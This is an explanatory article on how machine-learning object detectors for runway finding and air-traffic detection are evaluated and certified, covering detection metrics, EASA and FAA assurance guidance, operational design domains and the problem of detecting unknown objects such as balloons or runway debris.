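# Assuring machine-learning object detectors in aviation and autonomous systems when unknown objects can appear

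## How an object detector works and how its errors are counted

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Engineers train a neural network to do this on thousands of images in which every object of certain types already has a box and a label. Cars and robots use detectors to find people and vehicles. Proposed aviation uses include finding a runway, spotting other aircraft and checking that nobody is standing below a landing air taxi.

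Assurance means producing evidence that a detector is safe enough for its task. This is difficult partly because a detector learns a fixed list of object types, its known classes, and an aircraft will eventually encounter an object that is not on the list.

An object detector can, for example, find the runway in images from a forward-facing camera on an aircraft on final approach. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) divides the task into three stages. First, the detector draws a box around the runway. The second stage looks only inside the box and locates the runway's corners and edge lines. The third stage, which can be ordinary geometry, uses these to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway. The paper's data set contains about 110,000 synthetic images of approaches, from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the landing threshold.

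Many airports have several runways, so the number of boxes is not known in advance. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained on 6,730 real approach images with an average of 1.49 runways per image and a maximum of four.

### From image to boxes

The detector first turns pixels into features. Its backbone, a stack of neural-network layers, passes small learned filters over the image and produces coarser grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and shapes. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) note in *What's in the Black Box?* that the backbone does not locate or classify objects.

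The detector then lays candidate boxes over these grids. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every grid position, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical image has about 2,400 positions, and so roughly 21,600 anchors. A small network shifts the edges of each anchor to fit whatever it may contain and gives it an objectness score. The paper defines objectness as membership of a set of object classes, as opposed to background, so despite its name the score does not measure whether a region holds a physical thing of any kind.

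Next come the class scores. The detector rates each candidate against every known class and adjusts the box again. A runway detector may have only one class, while a detector for air traffic might have aeroplane, helicopter and drone. In the first version of YOLO, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, computed the final score as a product:

score = Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

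The last factor, intersection over union, measures how well the box fits the object. The network predicts the second and third factors together as one box confidence. A box confidence of 0.8 and a class probability of 0.9 therefore give a score of 0.72. Because this score is only the network's output, we cannot assume that 72 of 100 such boxes are right without checking.

The detector then discards boxes whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. Bougacha and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, and Miller and colleagues use 0.3. A lower threshold keeps more of the real runways, but also more roads and taxiways mistaken for runways.

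Several boxes usually remain on the same runway, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. For each class, NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains. When the highest-scoring box is not the best-placed one, NMS deletes a better box and keeps a worse one, which Miller and colleagues count among the five ways a detector can lose an object. NMS could also delete the box for one of two parallel runways if their boxes overlap in the image.

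Most convolutional detectors still depend on NMS, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). YOLO26 and transformer-based detectors can work without it because their training matches each object to a single prediction.

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, in which one network proposes regions and a second classifies them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO skip the proposals and score boxes across the whole image in a single pass. For a 640 × 480 image, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 proposals from Faster R-CNN and 163,206 candidate boxes from RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. One-stage detectors became popular for their speed, and YOLO26 takes 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics chip, depending on model size. Recent runway systems commonly use YOLO, although *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues,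 2025) uses Faster R-CNN. Both designs produce a large set of scored candidates and then filter it, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, so the difference between them is smaller for assurance than it looks.

### Overlap, recall and precision

Evaluators judge a predicted box by comparing it with the true box. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a predicted box of area 6 and a true box of area 9 share an area of 1. Together they cover 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, so the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07, which is a very poor match.

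In a more typical runway case, the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels, the union is 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. This box counts as correct at the usual pass mark of 0.5 but would fail at a stricter mark of 0.75.

The same error in pixels lowers the IoU of a small box far more than that of a large one. A sideways shift of five pixels reduces the IoU to 0.95 for a box 200 pixels wide, but to 0.60 for a box 20 pixels wide. Distant runways appear as small boxes, so a fixed IoU requirement is hardest to meet at the start of the approach.

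A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and overlaps an unmatched object by at least the pass mark. Any other detection is a false positive, and an object left without a match is a false negative. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that were right. Both depend on the confidence threshold. The table below shows how they change in an invented test with four runways and five boxes, sorted by score.

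| Box | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the detector has perfect precision and finds half of the runways. At 0.5, it finds three of the four but also produces one false box. Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole table as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each runway found raises recall by 0.25, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth runway adds nothing because no box matched it. With several classes, evaluators take the mean over classes (mAP). Many also average over ten IoU pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95, as Chigot and colleagues do.

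AP is convenient for ranking detectors, but it describes poorly how a detector will behave in service. If a hundred more false boxes followed box 5 in the table, all with lower scores, AP would still be 0.69. Similarly, one of Bougacha and colleagues' YOLO models returned 80,002 boxes for 53,610 target runways, so at least 26,392 boxes had no target of their own, yet its AP was 0.97 at the 0.5 pass mark. At 0.75, its AP fell to 0.81.

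The figure also depends on what the evaluators count as a target. Bougacha and colleagues define an operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Their ODD includes limits on the aircraft's position and angle relative to each runway, and some visible runways fall just outside those limits. A second model had learned to box these runways too. With the same set of boxes, it scored an AP of 0.87 when boxes around these runways counted as false positives and 0.97 when the runways counted as targets.

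### Four ways to be wrong

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts detection errors into six types. Four are enough for most purposes, because one of the other two combines two of those four, and the other is an extra box on an object that already has one.

- A missed object has no usable box at all.
- An invented object is a box on background, for instance a runway box on a motorway.
- A wrong label is a well-placed box with the wrong class.
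- A badly placed box has the right class and too little overlap, which in *TIDE* means an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.

One mistake can count as two errors. If the only box predicted for a runway has an IoU of 0.4, below the matching threshold, the box counts as a false positive and the unmatched runway counts as a false negative.

Detectors often miss even objects on the list. On COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, Miller and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. They traced each miss to the component that caused it. In 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, at least one candidate box covered the object properly, but the classifier scored every such box as background.

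AP does not account for some errors doing more harm than others. Bolya and colleagues contrast tumour detection, where a doctor can correct a loose box by hand, with robotic grasping, where a small offset spoils the grip. Runway detection is more like grasping, because the second stage searches for corners only inside the box. A box that cuts off a corner can lead to a wrong aircraft position without any visible sign of an error. This makes a badly placed box the most worrying error, closely followed by detecting a runway that isn't there. Cohen and colleagues therefore define correct behaviour as finding the runway and drawing a tight box around it.

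When a detector misses a runway, a pilot or another navigation system can at least notice that the detection is missing, but a detector that misses too often is useless. Chigot and colleagues trained one model only on real daytime images. Its AP fell from 58.6% by day to 15.2% at night, and it returned no box on one night image they show.

For collision avoidance, the order of severity changes, and missed aircraft come first. A loose box around another aircraft still gives a rough direction, and a helicopter labelled "aeroplane" still calls for a manoeuvre, but a system that relies on the detector alone will not react to an aircraft the detector misses. This argument is better documented for self-driving cars, where several studies reviewed by Miller and colleagues warn that missed objects could be catastrophic. False detections come second, since each one may cause a needless manoeuvre.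 Aviation uses such judgements about consequences to assign design assurance levels, which set how rigorous development must be.

### The closed-world assumption

Each of these counts requires a list of classes, and so does training. Ren and colleagues treat an anchor as a negative example when its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Suppose an air-traffic detector has aeroplanes, helicopters and drones on its list, and one training image also shows a hot-air balloon. Nobody has drawn a box around the balloon, so an anchor that fits it perfectly is a negative example, and training lowers its objectness. The first YOLO similarly sets the confidence target to zero for any grid cell that contains no labelled object.

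Han, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection*, describe the closed-world assumption, under which detectors recognise only predefined categories and treat everything else as background. *GOOD* (2022) explains that a model trained to class an unlabelled object as background will do the same with similar objects in use. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) describes these unlabelled objects as hidden, although they are plainly visible in the training images.

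A detector may ignore an unlisted object or mistake it for a known class. If no balloon appeared in the training images, the network was never trained to score balloons low, so the result depends on which learned features the balloon shares with a known class. The detector may then box it as a drone. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) attributes this to the network having to choose among the classes it knows, which it often does with high confidence. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, likewise note that unknown objects can receive high confidence as known categories. A confidence threshold does not protect against such high-confidence errors. A runway detector, for example, might miss a lorry on the runway or box a straight stretch of motorway as a runway.

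Standard test scores can hide the problem when the test labels cover only known classes. Ignoring a balloon then counts as correct and doesn't lower recall, so a detector could reach a perfect AP while missing every balloon. Adding balloons to the list of classes solves the problem for balloons but not for other unlisted objects. The field that tries to address this is called open-set object detection, a term with three different meanings in the literature. Anyone assuring a detector has to find evidence of how it behaves towards objects that appear in neither its training labels nor its test labels.

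## What aviation assurance demands of a learned component

Before approving an aircraft system, a regulator examines how its failures could hurt people and how its developers built and tested it. This practice predates neural networks in aircraft by decades and is poorly suited to trained detectors.

### Assuring conventional software

Safety engineers begin by listing the ways each function could fail and the worst effect of each failure. A landing aid that goes blank is usually less dangerous than one that shows a wrong position as valid. Failures with more severe effects must be less likely. For large aeroplanes, the European guidance AMC 25.1309 sets an allowable probability for each class of severity. ARP4754B, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, links each class to a design assurance level (DAL).

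| Class of failure | Worst effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
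| No safety effect | None | none | E |

In addition, no single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

These probabilities suit hardware, whose failure rates engineers can estimate. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from mistakes that were already there on the first flight. Issue 2 of the *Concept Paper* on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) notes that engineers do not quantify the reliability of software as such. They rely on the development process to remove mistakes, and the DAL sets how thorough that process must be. Developers of a level A program demonstrate that they met every objective for that level, not that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

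For software, those objectives come mainly from the standard DO-178C. Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew of an unsafe landing. Engineers turn this into a software requirement: "The software shall sound the warning when height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down." Programmers refine the requirement and write the code. They must trace every requirement to code that implements it, and all code to a requirement that justifies it.

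Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Code that no test runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision, here the height and the landing gear, can change the outcome by itself.

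DO-178C is one of several linked documents. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), ARP4754 covers the whole system, ARP4761 the safety assessment, and DO-254 the hardware.

### Where a trained detector breaks the chain

The requirement "height below 500 feet" is a comparison of two numbers, but nobody has a definition of a runway in pixels. For a requirement such as "detect a runway", developers instead supply thousands of labelled images, which become the working specification. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training and not from "shall" statements.

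The labelling rules now contain details that an engineer would once have written down, such as whether a runway just outside the operational design domain counts as a target. Training images can also add requirements that nobody intended. For example, an unlabelled balloon in an image is in effect a requirement to ignore balloons, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will never find it.

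The next link is traceability. A detector has millions of weights, and the training algorithm adjusts them all together, so no single weight implements "detect a runway" or has its own requirement to justify it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, describes a low-level design that a machine produces and engineers cannot trace directly to what the function needs. Without that traceability, engineers lose a protection against unintended behaviour. In ordinary code, a stray branch stands out because no requirement explains it. When a detector labels a motorway as a runway, the cause lies in the same weights that find real runways, so engineers cannot single it out in the same way.

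Structural coverage fails more completely. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and every image passes through nearly all of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage. This is true whether the image shows a runway or a motorway, and whether or not the detector returns the right boxes.

The links after training are easier to assure. Once developers freeze the weights, the program that applies them in the aircraft is ordinary software with a clear requirement to reproduce the trained network's outputs within a stated tolerance. EASA expects existing software guidance to cover most of this step. It has more reservations about graphics processors, whose timing can vary in ways that existing hardware guidance does not address. Full compliance with DO-178C would therefore be good evidence that the aircraft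 runs the network as trained, but it would provide very little evidence that the network can find runways.

Redundancy is also harder to rely on with learned detectors. Engineers reach strict targets by combining independent units: if two such units each fail once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But two detectors trained on the same images may both miss the same balloon, so their failures may not be independent. EASA therefore asks companies seeking approval to check that the errors of supposedly independent units are uncorrelated.

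There is little dispute that the existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. In 2021 a joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee published a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explaining why.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes replacing the broken links with learning assurance. It defines this as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and that it generalises and is robust enough. The component includes the network and the conventional processing around it, which for a detector would be steps such as resizing the image and removing duplicate boxes.

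Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA joins two Vs into a W, the first for learning and the second for putting the result into an aircraft:

1. Engineers write the component's requirements and define its ODD.
2. They collect, label and check images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
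3. They choose the network design and the training algorithm, and set acceptable levels of performance and stability.
4. They train the network, using the validation set to compare versions.
5. They measure the chosen version on the test set, which completes the first V.
6. They convert the network into software or hardware for the aircraft.
7. They repeat the measurements on the converted network, then test it inside the complete system.
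8. They check that the earlier checks were complete, for example that the test set covered the whole ODD.

Developers usually repeat parts of this process many times. If they respond to a poor test result by changing the data or the training, the test set has influenced the design and may no longer be independent. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data with the training and validation sets, and it should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. The 110,000 synthetic images of *LARD 2.0* would not meet that ideal on their own.

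At first, EASA will not accept learned components that contain items at DAL A or B, because it lacks experience with the guidance and has no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. Developers also may not lower the level of an item inside the component. These rules exclude, for now, any detector whose error alone could cause a crash, however good its records are. EASA also excludes networks that continue to learn in service.

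### What an ODD can list

EASA uses two terms for operating conditions. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes them in finer detail for the learned component. Werner and colleagues caution that the car industry uses "ODD" for the whole system. They also note that EASA prescribes no method for writing either description. They propose a set of tables and try it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data.

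An ODD for a runway detector might look like the following. The distances come from *LARD 2.0* and the other entries are invented.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the landing threshold | 280 to 6,000 metres |
| Light | sun at least 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | at least 5 kilometres |
| Camera angle | 15° below to 5° above the horizon |
| Blur from vibration | at most 2 pixels |
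| Runway surface | asphalt or concrete, with painted markings |

This list also needs to make the permitted distance depend on the visibility, because a runway 6,000 metres away is hard to see when visibility is 5 kilometres. EASA provides for such dependencies and also allows an ODD to be narrower than the operational domain. For instance, the aircraft might be approved to land at night while the detector is not approved for use then, and the rest of the system must work without the detector.

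Each of these entries has limits that someone can write down and compare with a measurement or a record. Objects do not vary along a scale that would allow such limits. EASA says it is impossible to codify every possible background in an image, and the same applies to every object that might stand on a runway or fly past it.

An applicant could add "objects on the runway: none" to the ODD, which would put a lorry on the runway outside it. But the aircraft would still have to detect the lorry, which is the original problem. The air-traffic detector has the same difficulty with the balloon. A balloon at noon, in clear air and at moderate range, is within the limits on light, visibility and distance, so a check of those conditions would find nothing abnormal.

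EASA asks applicants to plan for novelties and outliers when they define the operational design domain (ODD), to test the network on images unlike its training data, and to detect inputs outside the ODD during operation. It acknowledges that detecting these inputs could be much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. It does not specify which unfamiliar objects the tests should include.

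### Completeness, generalisation and stability

EASA suggests, as one check that a data set is complete, dividing the ODD into cells and counting the images in each. The six parameters above, with five steps each, give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. If *LARD 2.0* covered the same parameters and its images were spread evenly, each cell would hold about seven. EASA also expects applicants to evaluate performance over every pair of parameters. This is more manageable because six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations, for a total of 375.

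Checking that the data cover the operating conditions partly replaces structural coverage, which checks that tests exercise the lines of code. This can reveal missing combinations of the listed parameters, such as a distant runway in low sun, but not missing objects that no parameter describes, such as a balloon.

Images must also be representative, which means that each kind of image occurs about as often in the data as in service. Standard statistical tests can compare the distributions of altitudes or times of day, but EASA thinks such parameters may be too shallow for images. It suggests adding a discriminator, a function that should give a high probability to data from the expected distribution and a low probability to other data. To verify that it gives other data a low probability, developers need examples of such data, so they again have to decide what to include.

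EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete methods for learning assurance. Drawing on its results, Issue 2 concludes that completeness must be assessed case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement. This is a weakness in a framework where the data serve as a specification.

The objective on generalisation looks stricter, because it requires numbers. Applicants must bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the error in development and the error in service:

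G = |E_out − E_in|

E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. A bound takes the form P(G < ε) > 1 − δ. In words, over all the training sets that developers might have drawn, the chance that the gap is smaller than ε is more than 1 − δ. EASA gives a classic example:

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training images. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of a family of models as the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way. If N = 110,000, δ = 0.01 and d = 10,000, which is very low for a network with millions of weights, the bound is 0.53. A detector with a 2% error rate in training would then be guaranteed an error rate of no more than 55% in service, which is useless. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion images.

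EASA says that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless an unreasonable amount of data is available. For now, it points to bounds that do not depend on the network's complexity, which require a large test set in addition to the training data.

Both kinds of bound assume that the images in development and in service come from the same distribution. They also describe average error, so a detector could satisfy this objective and still fail on every unlisted object. If one image in 10,000 shows such an object, failing on all of these images raises the average error by only 0.0001.

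Stability has two separate objectives, one for training and one for the trained network. Developers should get a similar detector if they replace some training images, correct some labels or start from different random weights. Once the network is trained, its output should not change unduly when the camera adds a little noise, and developers must verify this across the whole operational design domain (ODD).

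A related objective on robustness covers harder cases, including fog, snow, images unlike the training data and adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. EASA considers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, promising for this objective but so far limited to local evaluations. Such a proof might cover small changes to one runway image but would not extend to a new object on that runway.

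### The rules in late 2026

Little of this is settled regulation. Issue 2 of the *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, is guidance for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation directors that it had published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. According to an EASA (2026) news release, the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. Comments were due by 12 August.

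EASA is developing formal rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA describes as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A second proposal is meant to apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation, and was planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

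The industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. It covers learning assurance up to DAL C for networks that stop learning before use. A first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

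*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report in the US national transportation library dated June 2026, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The project behind it ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report is better evidence of what was missing in 2024 than of what is missing now.

### Process and performance

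Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the approach of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as bottom-up and EASA's as top-down, because EASA writes general guidance before approving the first applications. The FAA agrees the necessary evidence with each applicant in a document called an issue paper, and it intends to build broader standards from that experience. It began with simple functions, such as a DAL D adviser that suggests cruising altitudes. Both agencies still start with less critical uses and frozen networks, and neither relaxes the assurance level on the grounds that the network is only one part of a larger system.

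They disagree more sharply about evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's characteristics, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to input changes, and its behaviour inside and outside the ODD. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

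The objection is serious because a team could follow every step of the W, keep perfect records and still produce a detector that misses balloons. Process evidence is indirect for conventional software too, but reviewers of that software can also read the code and trace it to requirements.

Issue 2 requires applicants to measure performance on the test set, both after training and after conversion, and to pass the results to the safety assessment. If that assessment needs numbers, the measurements must give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure will occur, with a margin for the generalisation gap. In a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE likewise call their draft performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". But the presentation also describes a deployed model as either correct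 and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which is hard to apply to a detector that finds 97 runways out of 100.

This is a reasonable answer for known classes, although it is difficult to derive a failure probability from a test score. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. At a recall of 97%, a detector would miss the runway in 3,240 of them. Whether those misses matter depends on how they cluster and how the rest of the system compensates for them. EASA asks applicants to analyse how later processing changes the failure probabilities, and acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis remains challenging.

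Both the reply and the FAA's alternative are much weaker for unknown objects. Tests of the deployed detector would show more about how it responds to a balloon than any record of its development could, but only if someone had thought to include one.

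## What counts as an unknown object

Developers have to define "unknown object" before they can include unknown objects in a test. An object is unknown if it is missing from the detector's training data, even if almost everyone would recognise it. A hot-air balloon, for example, can be a known object for one detector and an unknown object for another.

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* groups classes by their role in training:

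- Known classes have labelled positive examples, such as the air-traffic detector's aeroplanes, helicopters and drones.
- Known unknowns have labelled negative examples, which need not form meaningful categories. Developers might add images of clouds and kites, for instance, and mark them as things to ignore.
- Unknown unknowns do not appear in training at all.

The paper notes that nobody can train a detector to reject unknown unknowns, because training needs examples, and adding examples of an object, such as a balloon, would make it a known unknown.

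An unlabelled balloon in a training image is hard to place in any one group, because training treats it as a negative example, though nobody chose it as one. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues, 2022) counts every unlabelled object as unknown, whether or not it appears in the training images. This broad definition is more useful for assurance, because the detector has no label for the object in either case.

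### Five similar terms

Several research fields deal with unlisted objects, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Term | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-category detection | Recognise at run time that an input belongs to no known class | A classifier receives a cropped image of a balloon and returns "none of these" |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Flag any input from outside the training data's categories | A check flags the balloon, and also an image of a hangar wall |
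| Open-set object detection | Find known objects without mislabelling unknown ones, and in some versions find those too | A detector boxes an aeroplane and does not label the balloon beside it as a drone |
| Open-world object detection | Find unknown objects, then add them to the known classes | A detector boxes the balloon as "unknown", and engineers label it and retrain |
| Open-vocabulary detection | Find objects that the user names in text | An operator types "hot-air balloon" |

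The hangar wall illustrates a distinction made in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Out-of-distribution detection should flag any foreign input, while open-set recognition looks for new classes within the same domain, such as a new kind of aircraft. Researchers who apply out-of-distribution methods to detectors usually check the boxes that the detector has already drawn. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the standard benchmark for this approach, which does not penalise a detector that misses an unknown object altogether.

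Open-world detection also conflicts with EASA's exclusion of networks that learn in service. Engineers could still record unknown objects during flights and retrain the detector on the ground, but the new version would need its own evidence.

### Three versions of open-set object detection

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, point out that researchers use the term "open-set object detection" for two different problems. They number these I and II and propose problem III as a more practical alternative.

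- Problem I is to find every known object without being distracted by unknown ones. A detector that ignores the balloon succeeds, and one that labels it as a drone fails.
- Problem II is to find every unknown object as well and label it "unknown". Ignoring the balloon is now an error.
- Problem III is to find unknown objects only when they belong to a stated broader class, which the paper calls a super-class. If the super-class is "aircraft", the detector must find the balloon but can ignore a bird.

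Problem I may be enough for a runway detector if another system watches for obstacles. The detector has to find the runway and not mistake a motorway for one, but it does not have to detect a lorry. Problem I is too weak for collision avoidance. Fontanel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on city traffic that meets a wild animal on a country road. If the detector treats the animal as background, it has made no error under problem I, but the car may hit the animal.

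Problem III suits products that will gain new classes over time. Hosoya and colleagues describe a phone app that identifies animals and should detect species it was not trained on, and a driver-assistance system that should detect unfamiliar traffic signs in remote regions.

### The argument that problem II is ill-posed

Finding every unknown object sounds like what an aircraft needs. Hosoya and colleagues argue that the task is ill-posed, meaning that nobody can state clearly what a correct detector would do. Their argument has five steps:

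1. Detection involves deciding what to box and what to leave alone.
2. With a fixed list of classes, the labels settle this question.
3. In problem II an unknown object can be of any type outside the list, so nobody can specify the targets in advance.
4. The obvious way out is to box every object and then sort the boxes into known and unknown.
5. But "object" has no agreed boundary. Everyday photographs contain many things besides the 80 classes that COCO labels, and a car has wheels, mirrors and headlights that someone may or may not want to count.

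Image classification escapes the problem because somebody has already chosen the image, and "none of these" is a complete answer to it.

This seriously affects testing, because measured recall depends on what the labellers count as an object. Suppose a detector draws one box around a whole lorry in an image of a runway. If the test labels contain only the lorry, recall is 100%. If another labeller has also boxed two wheels, a mirror and two headlights, which is equally correct, the same output has a recall of one in six, or 17%.

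Researchers who work on problem II have to decide what counts as an unknown object, and they often do so implicitly. Fontanel and colleagues search their training images for regions that overlap no labelled box by more than 0.3 IoU. They treat a region as an unknown object if its objectness score is more than one standard deviation above the average for regions on labelled objects, and they train the detector to call these regions "unknown". Since the detector learns objectness from the labelled classes, an object that looks very different from all of them could score below the threshold.

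The fifth step is the weakest. Hosoya and colleagues say that whether a wheel counts as an object can depend on the application, so specifying the application might settle the question.

### Whether safety can supply the boundary

A safety engineer can specify what a detector must find without a general theory of objects. The requirement could be to find "anything solid on the runway" or "anything airborne". Aviation already has a definition of this kind. The FAA defines foreign object debris as any object, living or not, that is in an inappropriate place at an airport and has the capacity to injure staff and damage aircraft. This definition depends on the object's location and potential for harm, not its type.

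Such a boundary resolves the dispute about the tyre. A loose tyre on the runway needs its own bounding box, but a tyre attached to a lorry does not, because an aircraft that avoids the lorry also avoids the tyre. Testers could likewise accept a single box around a flock of birds, because the aircraft's manoeuvre is the same whether they count one flock or 200 birds.

The wording still needs limits. "Anything airborne" includes insects and raindrops, and "anything solid" includes grass cuttings. Engineers would have to set a minimum size and a detection distance, which the sensor may not meet. Suppose the requirement is to detect anything at least 5 centimetres across at 500 metres. If the camera's image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, each pixel spans about 13 centimetres at that distance, so a 5-centimetre object would be less than half a pixel wide.

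Cameras also record appearance, not solidity or weight. A block of foam can look like a block of concrete, and a dark patch may be a hole, a shadow or a puddle. A hole could damage an aircraft even though it is not a solid object.

One way to find debris is to list its common types. *FOD-A* (Munyer, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides a data set with more than 30,000 labelled examples in 31 categories. Most of the same team later argued, in *Foreign Object Debris Detection for Airport Pavement Images based on Self-supervised Localization* (Munyer, Brinkman and colleagues, 2022), that no list could be complete. They trained a network to compress and rebuild images, using 81,185 images of clean runways and taxiways. Because the network has learned only clean pavement, it should rebuild debris badly, and subtracting the rebuilt image from the original shows where the debris lies.

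Under this method, an unknown object is anything that does not look like clean pavement, rather than anything solid, so a fresh tyre mark could count. The method also needs careful tuning, because a network that rebuilds images too well reproduces the debris and flags nothing, while one that rebuilds them too poorly cannot separate debris from pavement. The team filmed from a drone at 30, 60 and 140 feet but used only the 30-foot footage, at 0.1 inch per pixel, because the rest had lost too much detail. A camera on an approaching aircraft would capture far less detail than the drone did at 30 feet.

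The reply from safety therefore shows that the task can be stated for a particular use. Engineers can write down which unlisted objects a detector must find, and testers can put such objects on a runway and count how many the detector finds. In effect, this turns problem II into a version of problem III with a super-class based on harm.

But it loses one advantage of problem III. Hosoya and colleagues expect unknown objects to be easier to find when they share a super-class with known ones, because members of a super-class, such as animals, tend to look alike. They concede that the choice of super-class is arbitrary, and the methods they tested did poorly even with visually similar classes. A requirement to detect any solid object on a runway is easy to write but could be very hard to meet, because those objects may have no visual features in common.

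### A balloon, a painted cross and the Tempe crash

For the air-traffic detector, a collision-avoidance requirement is better based on the super-class "anything airborne above a minimum size" than on "aircraft". Both include a hot-air balloon, which is legally an aircraft, but only the first includes a large bird or a loose advertising banner. Labelling the balloon "unknown" would be enough, as long as the rest of the system responds to that label.

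A painted cross on a closed runway means that pilots must not land there. A runway detector that has never seen one may still draw a perfect box around the runway, which would be correct by every measure of detection. The cross changes whether the pilot may use the runway, which makes it a different kind of problem from an object that hides or imitates a known one. "Anything solid on the runway" does not cover it either, because it is paint. Developers could add the cross as a known class or get the runway's status from another source, but a better method for finding unknown objects would not necessarily help.

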